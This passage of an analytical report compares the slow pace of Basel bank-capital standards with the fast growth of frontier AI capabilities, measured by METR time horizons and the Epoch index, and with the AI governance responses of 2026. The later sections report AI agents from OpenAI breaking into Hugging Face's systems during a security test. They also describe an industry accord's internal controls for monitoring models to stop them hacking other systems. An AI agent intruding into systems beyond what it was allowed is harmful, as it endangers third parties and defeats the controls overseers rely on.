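Weaker rules can spread between countries, as delays can. Barr expects that the American decision to drop the output floor will encourage others to do the same, and he fears a "race to the bottom". Decisions abroad can also influence the United States. The 2023 plan included minimum amounts of collateral for certain short-term loans backed by securities, which the EU and Britain had not adopted. The 2026 plan removed them, as Simpson Thacher notes.

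### Failure of the standard or correction of a mistake?

Critics of the delay see it as a failure of the Basel standard. Members agreed in 2017 to make banks' capital figures more reliable and easier to compare between countries. Nine years later, the United States, which has the most important trading banks, has no final rule, and its draft leaves out the output floor, which was central to that purpose. In *Courting Crisis*, Kress and two co-authors (2026) argue that the 2026 proposals would "substantially weaken" the rules for the largest American banks. On this view, the delay gave banks time to lobby and outlasted the officials who had supported the stricter plan.

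Supporters of the new plan see it as a correction to requirements that overstate risk. Capital is expensive for banks, so such requirements can raise the cost of loans or push lending to firms outside bank regulation. Waller (2026), in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals*, wrote that "capital requirements are not free" and that the benefits must be weighed against the costs to customers. Bowman (2026), in *Capital Rules for the Real Economy*, said that the changes would match requirements to actual risk and remove overlaps. The argument about overlap is serious, because the stress tests and the new trading charges can both require capital for the same loss. American banks are also less exposed to a late rule than they were in 2008. According to Aiken and colleagues, the largest have more than doubled their capital since the crisis, adding over $1 trillion.

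The correction argument is most convincing for the parts of the 2023 plan that went beyond Basel. Removing the extra 20 points on mortgages brings the American rule closer to the international standard, and the agencies could have avoided that dispute by following the Basel text. The argument is less convincing for the output floor, which the 2023 plan took directly from Basel and the agencies have now dropped. Neither argument explains the delay before July 2023, when the agencies had not yet published a proposal to fight over or correct.

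Another possible explanation is that delay lets states keep control of what they delegate. Governments leave the Basel negotiations to central bankers and supervisors, but a state that sets its own timetable can reconsider the result after it learns what the rules would cost its banks, or after an election changes who runs its agencies. The US treatment of small-business loans fits this explanation well. The United States omitted Basel's lower capital charge for these loans from its 2006 draft of Basel II, and it has omitted the equivalent from both of its plans for Basel III.

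## How much does AI change during one rule-making cycle?

The final Basel III reforms are years late in some countries, but they still fit most of the business they cover, because a mortgage works in much the same way in 2026 as it did in 2017. Frontier AI changes much faster. By one widely used measure, the length of the tasks the best models can complete doubles every four to seven months. If that continued for 27 months, a short time for an international financial standard, the length would grow by a factor of 14 to 108. But that measure comes from software tasks under test conditions, and it is a poor guide to how much harm or economic change the models will bring.

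### Time horizon

The measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The nonprofit that developed it explains the method in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to carry out tasks and records how long they take. An AI agent, meaning a model that has tools and can work in many steps, then attempts each task six times. Success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to that decline. In simplified form:

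Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon and b sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is two hours and b is 1. The model then succeeds in half its attempts at two-hour tasks, in 80% at 30-minute tasks and in 20% at eight-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is therefore 30 minutes. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours.

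*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR enlarged the test from 170 tasks to 228 and published new estimates (METR, 2026). GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had a 50% horizon of about 3.5 minutes. GPT-5, released in August 2025, reached 214 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released later that year, reached 320. The doubling time was 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. METR corrected an error in its calculations in March 2026, so these figures are approximate.

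The values soon reached the limit of the test. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. An update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

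### Doublings during a negotiation

If a measure doubles every d months and a rule takes L months, the measure doubles L/d times in that period:

Growth factor = 2^(L/d)

If the doubling time is four months, 27 months contain 6.75 doublings, which is growth by a factor of about 108 (2^6.75). If it is seven months, they contain just under 3.9 doublings, and the factor is about 14. The table applies the formula to four agreements. The figure for Basel II is calculated from the start of the review in 1998.

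| Time to reach agreement | Example | Growth if d = 4 months | Growth if d = 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | A fast international agreement on AI | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |
| 27 months | The first part of Basel III, after the 2008 crisis | 108 times | 14 times |
| 36 months | The Basel standard on crypto-assets | 512 times | 35 times |
| 72 months | Basel II | about 262,000 times | about 1,250 times |

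Seven months is the long-run doubling time, and four months falls between METR's estimates for the periods since 2023 (about 4.3 months) and since 2024 (about 2.9 months). A three-month doubling time would also fit the data and would mean a 512-fold increase over 27 months. The table also leaves out transposition and phase-in, which for Basel standards have often taken longer than the talks.

The 72-month row is not a forecast. Multiplying 12 hours by 262,000 would give a task of more than three million hours, or about 1,570 years of work for one person at 2,000 hours a year. METR counts a task as long only if nobody can split it into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour problems do not make a thousand-hour task. It is unclear whether any single task of 1,570 years exists, and nobody could time people on it. The row also extends the four-month pace for six years, although that pace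 is based on only about three years of data.

The row shows how quickly predictions diverge. The two doubling times give results that differ by a factor of about 1.5 after five months and by a factor of 210 after 72 months. People drafting an agreement over five months can therefore have a fair idea of the models it will apply to, but people starting a six-year negotiation cannot.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

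A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, and most benchmarks cover only one kind of skill. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI puts the gap between GPT-5 and its successor, GPT-5.5, at about 8 points.

Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score on the index had risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. At that rate, the score would rise by about 32 points during a 27-month negotiation, or four times the increase from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Epoch AI estimated that progress was slower before April 2024, at about 8 points a year, compared with about 15 afterwards, though it warned that the data from before 2023 are very uncertain. The Russian technology site iXBT reported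 in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's own version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

According to the technology writer Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, about five index points corresponded to one doubling of the 80% time horizon in METR's sample. By this rule of thumb, a rise of 14 points a year means 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months, and the older rate of 8 points a year means one every 7.5 months. These are almost the same two doubling times as in METR's data, which is some evidence that neither is an accident of one test. But the two measures share a weakness. Epoch AI notes that the evidence for faster progress comes mostly from programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can easily train for it. Progress may not have sped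 up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

### How long tests and leading models last

Another measure of the pace is how long a hard test stays hard. When METR enlarged its task set on 29 January 2026, it more than doubled the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. Even then, it acknowledged that the newest models failed relatively few tasks. By 5 March Cotra, who works at METR, described the test as nearly saturated, meaning the best models could solve almost all of it. The 16-hour warning followed on 8 May, 99 days after the launch. That is little longer than a normal Basel consultation, so a standard that named this test in its first draft might have needed a different test soon after the comments arrived.

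Replacing a test also takes longer as models improve, because the new tasks are longer and people have to be timed on them. Timing two experts on each of 50 tasks that last 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of skilled work. METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

Regulators may care more about which models to examine than about scores. GPT-4 led Epoch's index for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Between then and June 2026, the lead changed hands 17 times, and a model typically stayed on top for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. METR needs at least one to two weeks to test a model, a large part of a seven-week lead. If the pattern held, the leader would change about 17 times during a 27-month negotiation.

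Many of these changes probably mattered little for safety. At 14 points a year, the best score rises by about two points in seven weeks. Epoch's margin of error for a single model can be wider than that. For example, the 90% interval for OpenAI's o1, which led for just over three months, runs from 140.9 to 143.7. If a rule applied only to the leading model, the model it covered would keep changing, often because of differences too small to measure.

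### How far the measures can be trusted

The growth factors are less exact than they look. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human working time. He found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for models than tasks that take 2 minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some doublings in the historical trend were easier than others, and nobody knows how hard the next ones will be.

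Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that no measure of AI has a unit that always stands for the same amount of ability, whereas one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale. The same models can follow a straight line on Epoch's index and an exponential curve on METR's chart. If Lewis is right, "108 times" describes the length of tasks in METR's collection, and it would be wrong to call the models 108 times more capable or more dangerous.

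Test tasks are also tidier than real work. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people it times lack background knowledge, as a new employee would. An experienced employee might finish the same job much faster. Naam compares the charts with records of how staff at OpenAI and Google actually use AI. He calculates that models succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that take a human up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on the benchmarks are 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. The OpenAI figure includes his own upward adjustment for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible.

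OpenAI's figures support Naam on the level of ability, but they also show fast improvement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. Part of the rise may come from staff changing which tasks they give the agents. The rate also varied by task, from 79% for monitoring model training to 25% for writing some kinds of code. METR found a similar unevenness in November. When it asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff judged none of the results useful.

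None of these measures tracks harm directly. A model can improve at programming without becoming more useful to a criminal, and a small gain in one skill can matter a lot. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find flaws in software without human help. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 large organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious flaws in June, more than three and a half times the highest monthly figure before the model's release. The timing does not prove that the model caused the increase, but it suggests that a new ability can have effects outside the laboratory within about two months, faster than any of the financial procedures described so far.

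Firms generally adopt AI much more slowly than developers improve it. A company has to connect a model to its data, change how people work and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Even OpenAI's researchers, who have strong reasons to use the newest agents, were still expanding their use in autumn 2026. The median researcher's daily use, measured at list prices, rose by 62% in a month, to $2,400. Slow adoption gives regulators more time to deal with harms that depend on widespread use, such as errors in automated lending decisions, but not with harms that one skilled user can cause on the day a model comes out.

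### Disagreement about future speed

In November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the company's use of its own AI. Naam cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot settle the question because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

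Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027, a rapid cycle in which AI systems build ever better AI systems. Most people who worry about such risks still think the extreme dangers are more likely a few years away, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Naam thinks forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overstate progress on real work.

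These disagreements matter a great deal for a long negotiation. Over 27 months, the four-month trend would produce 108-fold growth. If the whole frontier moved twice as fast, growth would be about 11,600-fold, and if it fell back to the seven-month trend, growth would be 14-fold. Recent forecasts can be too low as well as too high. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was a horizon of 24 hours, but seven weeks later she thought that was much too low.

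### What ages quickly in a standard

A slow procedure most harms the parts of a standard that describe particular models or tests. Named test sets are the clearest example, since METR's lasted 99 days before METR issued its warning.

Numerical thresholds can become outdated even if no model changes. Suppose a rule written in 2025 had applied to every model with a time horizon above three hours. METR's original test put GPT-5 at 138 minutes, but the enlarged test of January 2026 put it at 214 minutes, which would have brought it under the rule. New results can also change older scores on the Epoch index, and Epoch has since changed its statistical method. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes the new one. A threshold can also become too broad. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models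 by about four months on average. A threshold set at the level of today's best model could therefore apply to freely available models before a consultation and redrafting were over. Thresholds based on computing power have related problems.

Lists of dangerous capabilities last somewhat longer, because the broad categories change slowly. Cyberattacks will probably remain on any such list, but the details go out of date faster. A list from early 2026 could have treated AI finding software flaws on its own as a future risk, and it would have needed rewriting by the summer.

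Duties on developers go out of date more slowly. A rule can require a company to test each new model for specified kinds of harm, report the results and any serious incidents to an authority, and keep records for later inspection. Such a rule still makes sense when another company takes the lead or a better test appears. OpenAI itself argues that the law should require developers to track and publish signs that AI is speeding up AI research. That requirement need not name any model or score.

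These duties have weaknesses too. Somebody must decide which tests are good enough and update that decision regularly. A company can report a conclusion while withholding the evidence, as Anthropic did when it removed material from METR's report. The event that triggers a duty can also become outdated. METR's study of Anthropic included models the company had not yet released, so a duty to test before public release could come too late for risks that arise while staff use a model internally.

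Banking rules show that a number can last if the definitions behind it can change. The 8% minimum capital ratio dates from 1988, but the Basel Committee has rewritten the risk weights used to calculate it several times. The G-SIB rules separate the fixed part from the changeable part more fully, because the list of banks can change every year while the scoring method stays the same.

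## Does a crisis speed up agreement?

The financial crisis of 2008 greatly sped up international agreement on bank rules. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008, and 27 months later the Basel Committee adopted the first part of Basel III. The committee had published its first full draft a year earlier, whereas it spent five years negotiating Basel II. The crisis sped up the later stages much less, and banks had until 2019 to meet the new rules in full. In the summer of 2026, incidents involving AI agents also led to agreements within months, but by early December none contained a rule that a government could enforce against an AI company.

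### The timetable after Lehman

| Event | Date | Months after Lehman's failure |
|---|---|---|
| G20 leaders meet in Washington | November 2008 | 2 |
| Basel Committee adopts emergency market risk rules ("Basel 2.5") | July 2009 | 10 |
| Basel Committee adopts the first part of Basel III | December 2010 | 27 |
| G20 leaders endorse the FSB's standard for dealing with failed banks | November 2011 | 38 |
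| Basel III capital rules start to apply | January 2013 | 52 |
| Basel III capital rules reach full strength | January 2019 | 124 |

Before the crisis, the G20 was a meeting of finance ministers and central bank governors. Its heads of government first met as a group at the Washington summit, where they agreed an action plan whose most urgent tasks were due by the end of March 2009. At Pittsburgh in September 2009, they gave regulators until the end of 2010 to agree new capital rules.

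By then the Basel Committee had already changed the rules for trading. Banks had based their capital for market risk on value-at-risk, which they calculated from recent price movements. After several calm years the results were low, and many banks then lost far more on their trades than they had capital to cover. Basel 2.5 made banks do a second calculation with prices from a year of severe losses, and add the two. In simplified form:

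Capital for market risk = 3 × normal value-at-risk + 3 × stressed value-at-risk

A bank with a normal value-at-risk of $10 million and a stressed value-at-risk of $25 million needed $30 million of capital before the change and $105 million after it. Basel 2.5 also introduced a charge for the risk that the issuer of a traded bond defaults or loses its credit rating, and raised the charges for complex securitisations. In *Just get it done*, a speech he gave as the committee's Secretary General, Esho (2025) described the early changes to market risk and securitisation as "very targeted and quick responses" to the crisis.

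Basel III went further, raising the minimum for common equity, the highest-quality capital, from 2% of risk-weighted assets to 4.5% and adding a buffer of 2.5%. A bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets had needed $2 billion of common equity and would now need $7 billion. If its common equity falls between $4.5 billion and $7 billion, it may keep operating but must limit its dividends and bonuses. The committee also adopted a leverage ratio, as well as two liquidity ratios that require banks to prepare for withdrawals by lenders and depositors.

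According to Esho, this first part of Basel III did not change how banks calculate their risk-weighted assets. That is probably a large part of why it was agreed so quickly. Negotiators could raise the required percentage without reopening the risk weights, which had caused so many disputes over Basel II. They returned to the calculation in the final reforms of 2017, more than nine years after Lehman's failure.

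The FSB's *Key Attributes of Effective Resolution Regimes*, which G20 leaders endorsed in November 2011, took longer than Basel III. They list the powers a national authority needs to close or restructure a failing bank without using public money, including the powers to replace its managers, sell parts of its business and turn some of its debts into shares so that investors bear the losses. No earlier international standard covered these powers, and they affect each country's insolvency and property law.

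### Why the talks went quickly

The leaders' deadline made it politically risky to object. A member of the Basel Committee can normally delay a text without attracting much attention, but in 2010 a regulator who did so would have caused their head of government to break a public promise to the other leaders.

GHOS, which oversees the committee, also set the new minimum, the buffer and the timetable itself, at a single meeting on 12 September 2010. Its members run the institutions that have to apply the rules, so they could trade a higher number for a later date without seeking new instructions from a superior. The timetable seems to have been part of the bargain. Seven weeks earlier, one country had refused to commit until it knew both the numbers and the transition period. It joined the September agreement, which gave banks more than eight years to comply in full.

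Regulators also had drafts to work from. In October 2007 the committee first consulted on a charge for default risk in trading, and it published a revised proposal in July 2008, two months before Lehman failed. In April 2008 the Financial Stability Forum, the FSB's predecessor, had recommended more capital for complex securities and better liquidity management. Counting from Lehman's failure therefore makes Basel 2.5 look faster than it was. The crisis gave members a reason to adopt proposals they had already started to negotiate.

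Finally, banks could not easily resist. Many had survived on public money and guarantees, so voters and ministers gave little weight to their warnings about the cost of regulation. In ordinary times such warnings can delay a standard for years, and they are often exaggerated. Esho cites the committee's impact studies of the final Basel III reforms, which followed the same 29 large banks over time. In 2017 the median bank's figures implied that required capital would rise by about 8%, and some banks reported increases of 20% to 50%. By the end of 2024 the median increase was close to zero. Esho thinks banks had both adjusted their business and inflated their first estimates.

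Members can also agree quickly without an emergency of this size, as they did on Basel I. But in 2010 the committee wrote a much longer text, and it had enlarged its membership the year before.

### Where the speed ended

The Basel III timetable raised capital requirements in steps. A bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets would need $3.5 billion of common equity in 2013 and $4.5 billion in 2015, but would not need the full $7 billion until January 2019, more than ten years after Lehman's failure. The United States and the European Union both missed the January 2013 start date and began applying the rules a year later.

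The long phase-in did less harm than these dates suggest. Esho reports that the average common equity ratio of large European banks rose from 6.5% in 2011 to 13.5% in 2017, and that banks had made most of the adjustment by then. One likely reason is that investors compared banks with the final requirement rather than the one in force at the time. All committee members have since put the standards of 2010 to 2014 into force, so the fast talks did produce lasting rules.

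The committee softened one of the liquidity rules before it applied to anyone. The liquidity coverage ratio compares the assets that a bank can sell quickly with the cash that it would lose in a bad month:

Liquidity coverage ratio = liquid assets ÷ net cash outflow in 30 days of stress, which must be at least 100%

The 2010 text required banks to assume that companies would withdraw 75% of their uninsured deposits, excluding money kept for payments and similar services. In January 2013 GHOS cut that figure to 40%, so a bank with $10 billion of such deposits needed $4 billion of liquid assets to cover them instead of $7.5 billion. GHOS also allowed banks to count some shares and mortgage-backed securities as liquid, and to phase in the requirement from 60% in 2015 to 100% in 2019. The bank therefore needed only $2.4 billion in the first year. The 2010 text had provided for a review, so the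 change was partly a planned correction of rough estimates. But banks had also warned that the stricter version would reduce lending, and governments were more willing to listen in early 2013, when much of Europe was in recession.

Derivatives reform missed its deadline. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else, such as a currency or an interest rate. Before the crisis, banks made most of these contracts directly with each other, and when a large firm failed, nobody could tell who would lose money. At Pittsburgh, G20 leaders promised that by the end of 2012 all standardised derivatives would go through central counterparties, which stand between buyer and seller and pay if one of them defaults. The first American clearing requirement took effect in March 2013 and the first European one in June 2016.

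The same leaders set the capital and derivatives deadlines at the same summit, when banks were in the same weak position, so differences in political pressure or lobbying don't easily explain why only the capital deadline was met. For capital, regulators had to agree on a text by the end of 2010. For derivatives, legislatures had to pass laws, market regulators had to write detailed rules and firms had to connect to clearing systems, all by the end of 2012. Leaders at a summit can hurry officials who negotiate with each other, but they have much less influence over how quickly parliaments pass laws or firms connect their computer systems.

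The market risk rules also returned to an ordinary pace. The committee saw Basel 2.5 as a temporary fix, but its review of the trading rules lasted from 2012 to 2019, and most members were still not applying the revised rules in autumn 2026. The crisis reforms as a whole were still incomplete after 17 years. An interim review published in October 2025 (FSB, 2025) found that members had not implemented the G20's reforms fully, on time and consistently, which left the financial system vulnerable to shocks.

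### Do crises produce bad rules?

A quick agreement is useful only if the rule is good. The American law professor Roberta Romano argues that legislators who act straight after a crash know too little about its causes and are under public pressure to do something. They then adopt whatever proposals are available, and the resulting laws are hard to repeal. She proposes that such laws expire, or undergo a compulsory review, after some years.

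Basel 2.5 supports part of this criticism. By adding normal and stressed value-at-risk together, the committee made banks hold capital twice for some losses. It also kept value-at-risk as the basis of the calculation, replacing it with expected shortfall only in the later trading rules. Several of the new charges applied to the types of security that had caused the losses of 2007 and 2008, but a later crisis may come from somewhere else. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California withdrew $42 billion in a day, much faster than the outflows assumed in the liquidity coverage ratio.

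John Coffee, another American law professor, replies that reformers seldom get a better chance than a crisis. Financial firms always follow regulation closely, but the public pays attention only after it has lost money. If legislators wait until they fully understand a crisis, the firms will have recovered their influence. An expiry date would give the firms a second chance to remove the law after the public has stopped paying attention. The softening of the liquidity coverage ratio fits this account, although the committee had planned a review from the start.

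The history of the trading rules best supports Coffee's argument. If the Basel Committee had skipped Basel 2.5 and waited for a better design, it would have had no new text until 2016, and banks in most member countries would still be using the old method in 2026. A clumsy rule that forced banks to hold more capital was probably better than no new rule for all those years.

The kind of rule members adopt in a hurry also matters. Common equity absorbs a loss whether it comes from mortgages, derivatives or a pandemic. Esho summarises three evaluations by the committee, which found that banks would have faced greater stress during Covid-19 without Basel III and public support, and that the reforms had no considerable negative effect on lending. The committee was judging its own work, and the public support makes it hard to measure how much the capital rules contributed. Even so, the evidence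 suggests that extra capital helped in a crisis nobody had in mind when writing the rules.

Hasty rules may cause more trouble in AI than in banking, because AI has no protection as general as bank capital. Independent tests, incident reports and the ability to shut a system down could help against many kinds of failure. But regulators don't yet have the decades of data on how well these measures work that they had for bank capital.

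### What happened after the AI incidents of 2026

During a security test in July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". The National reported that by the end of August, more than 1,300 technology employees had signed an open letter warning that the world lacks the tools to deliberately control the pace of frontier AI.

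Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the FSB, raised the subject with the G20 in a letter dated 28 August and published on 31 August, about seven weeks after the break-in (A&O Shearman, *FSB letter to G20 finance ministers on financial stability risks*, 2026). Bailey warned that frontier AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk. According to Erkul Dayanc (2026), he was especially worried that many financial firms depend on a small number of technology suppliers, since an attack on one supplier could disrupt many firms at once. He added that many countries have no protocols for managing the development, release and deployment of frontier models. The FSB (2026) reports in its summary of the letter that he asked authorities to take "appropriate steps" to support safe release globally. He did not propose a standard, so negotiations on one have not begun.

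The G20's response was very different from that of 2008. It created the FSB less than seven months after Lehman failed. On 1 September, however, a White House official said that the United States would press other members not to create new AI oversight bodies (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). The United States holds the G20 presidency and will host the leaders in Miami on 14 and 15 December (Cotidianul, 2026, *SUA nu îi invită pe șefii FMI și Băncii Mondiale*). This year's finance agenda includes a review of the regulations that followed the 2008 crisis (NDTV Profit, *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*).

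Two countries moved faster than the G20. The United States and China had held a first round of talks on AI before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). On 25 September, the last day of the visit, the White House announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two governments' statements side by side. They match closely, except that the American one uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Disagreement over the term could easily have delayed a joint text, and the two governments avoided this by publishing separate statements.

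The US-China channel for AI incidents will be harder to set up than to announce. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one country tells the other, and probably employ technical staff. Similar domestic steps held up derivatives reform.

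On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He did not say whether the incident channel was working (VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese news agency Xinhua gave a more general account, quoting Xi as saying that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*,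 2026).

On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would also establish "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no content, date or method of enforcement. The announcement was still a change of position, because Trump had argued until then that regulation would help China overtake the United States.

### The White House Accord

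On 29 September, about eleven weeks after the break-in, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Accord fills one page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company promises four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor its models during training and use, for example to stop them from hacking other systems
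- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and repairs them
- an outside auditor who assesses both
- an independent committee of the company's board that reads the audit reports and makes sure that managers correct the faults

Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out that the Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism and does not seem to apply to the rest of the industry. Trump called the Accord "morally binding".

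On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). It has 120 days to recommend what role the federal government should play in regulating AI, which gives it until the beginning of February 2027, counting from the announcement. After the group's first meeting in mid-October, Clayton said it had agreed on a way to make sure that companies carry out the Accord (RedState, 2026, *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge*).

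The companies received dates only on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists them from a White House statement. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a process for its internal controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance. If the companies keep to these dates, the whole structure will be in place about four months after the signing, far sooner than any Basel standard has come into force. However, the companies will write their own minimum standards, so some could have stricter controls than others.

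Congress has moved more slowly. Members have introduced several bills and drafts, some of them bipartisan, but have not agreed on which ideas should become law, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The proposals include federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" for stopping a system. Members also disagree about whether a federal law should override state laws. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027 and want stricter rules, but Trump said before the midterm elections that he would veto their legislation, as Newsweek's *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* reports. The advocacy group Irreplaceable wants to halt frontier AI development until Congress has had time to write good laws.

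### How the two crises compare

| | Financial crisis of 2008 | AI incidents of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Damage done | Bank failures, public rescues and a global recession | Break-ins to computer systems, with no comparable economic loss |
| Text ready to adopt | An existing capital ratio and several published drafts | Voluntary schemes and bills without agreed content |
| Who agreed | Heads of government, then the heads of central banks and supervisors | Trump and six company heads; separately, Trump and Xi |
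| Binding force | None internationally, but national law followed | None; company boards check compliance |

The Accord took eleven weeks and Basel 2.5 took ten months, but the Accord has more in common with the Washington summit's action plan, which leaders agreed after two months. A fairer comparison is how far each response had got after almost five months. By that point in the earlier crisis, January 2009, the Basel Committee had published the complete draft of Basel 2.5 for comment. By early December 2026, neither the G20 nor the US–China dialogue had produced a draft rule for frontier AI.

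The difference in damage probably explains much of this. In 2008 governments were paying for the failures and had become part-owners of some banks, so they had a direct financial interest in preventing another crisis. In 2026 the public was worried, with 64% of Americans saying in a September AP-NORC poll that AI was developing too fast, but few voters had lost anything. A series of outages in the autumn disrupted email, air travel and banking, but according to Newsweek, Clayton said that investigators had found no cyberattack behind them, so they were not clear evidence of harm from AI either.

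A larger disaster might produce faster agreement, but relying on one would be dangerous. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist quoted by AP, compares the race to build superintelligence to Russian roulette. Banks could be rescued and rebuilt while regulators wrote Basel III. If Russell is right about the danger, a severe AI failure may leave no time for a similar recovery.

The lack of a prepared text is easier to put right. The Basel Committee could act in 2009 because its experts had been arguing over drafts since 2007, before most of them knew they would soon need the drafts. Governments had less prepared material on AI when the incidents occurred. The White House had proposed principles for legislation in March 2026, and in June, according to Crowell & Moring, Trump had ordered a voluntary scheme for examining frontier models before release. Neither sets a measurable requirement that governments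 could tighten in an emergency, as they tightened the capital ratio in 2010. Governments could write one now and adopt it after the next incident, if they agree on how to measure what it requires.

AI also differs from banking in who has the authority to make rules. The people who settled Basel III had legal power over the banks concerned and could write the rules in their own countries. Heads of AI companies can promise to control their own models, but they can't bind a competitor who did not sign. Trump and Xi lead the two countries with the strongest AI companies and could turn an agreement between them into national rules, though Trump would need Congress for many of them. So far they have mostly agreed to keep talking. Senator Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues have asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with Xi on the development, testing and use of frontier models (Senate Commerce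 Committee, *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*).

Basel III was no more legally binding between countries than the Accord is. Its strength came from the national rules that followed and from public comparison of those rules with the international text. American law may give the Accord some indirect force. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices, and a company that publicly promised an audit but did not carry it out might face a deception claim. But under the Accord, audit reports go to the company's own board, and unless companies also publish them, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a promise has been broken.

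## How quickly did financial standard-setters respond to crypto-assets and stablecoins?

The Basel Committee set out its first expectations for banks that deal in crypto-assets in March 2019 and adopted a full standard in December 2022, 45 months later. Members were to apply it from January 2026. By then the committee had decided to review it, and in late November 2026 it still had no new text to propose. The FSB and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, agreed on their first crypto rules sooner, but many countries took years to apply them.

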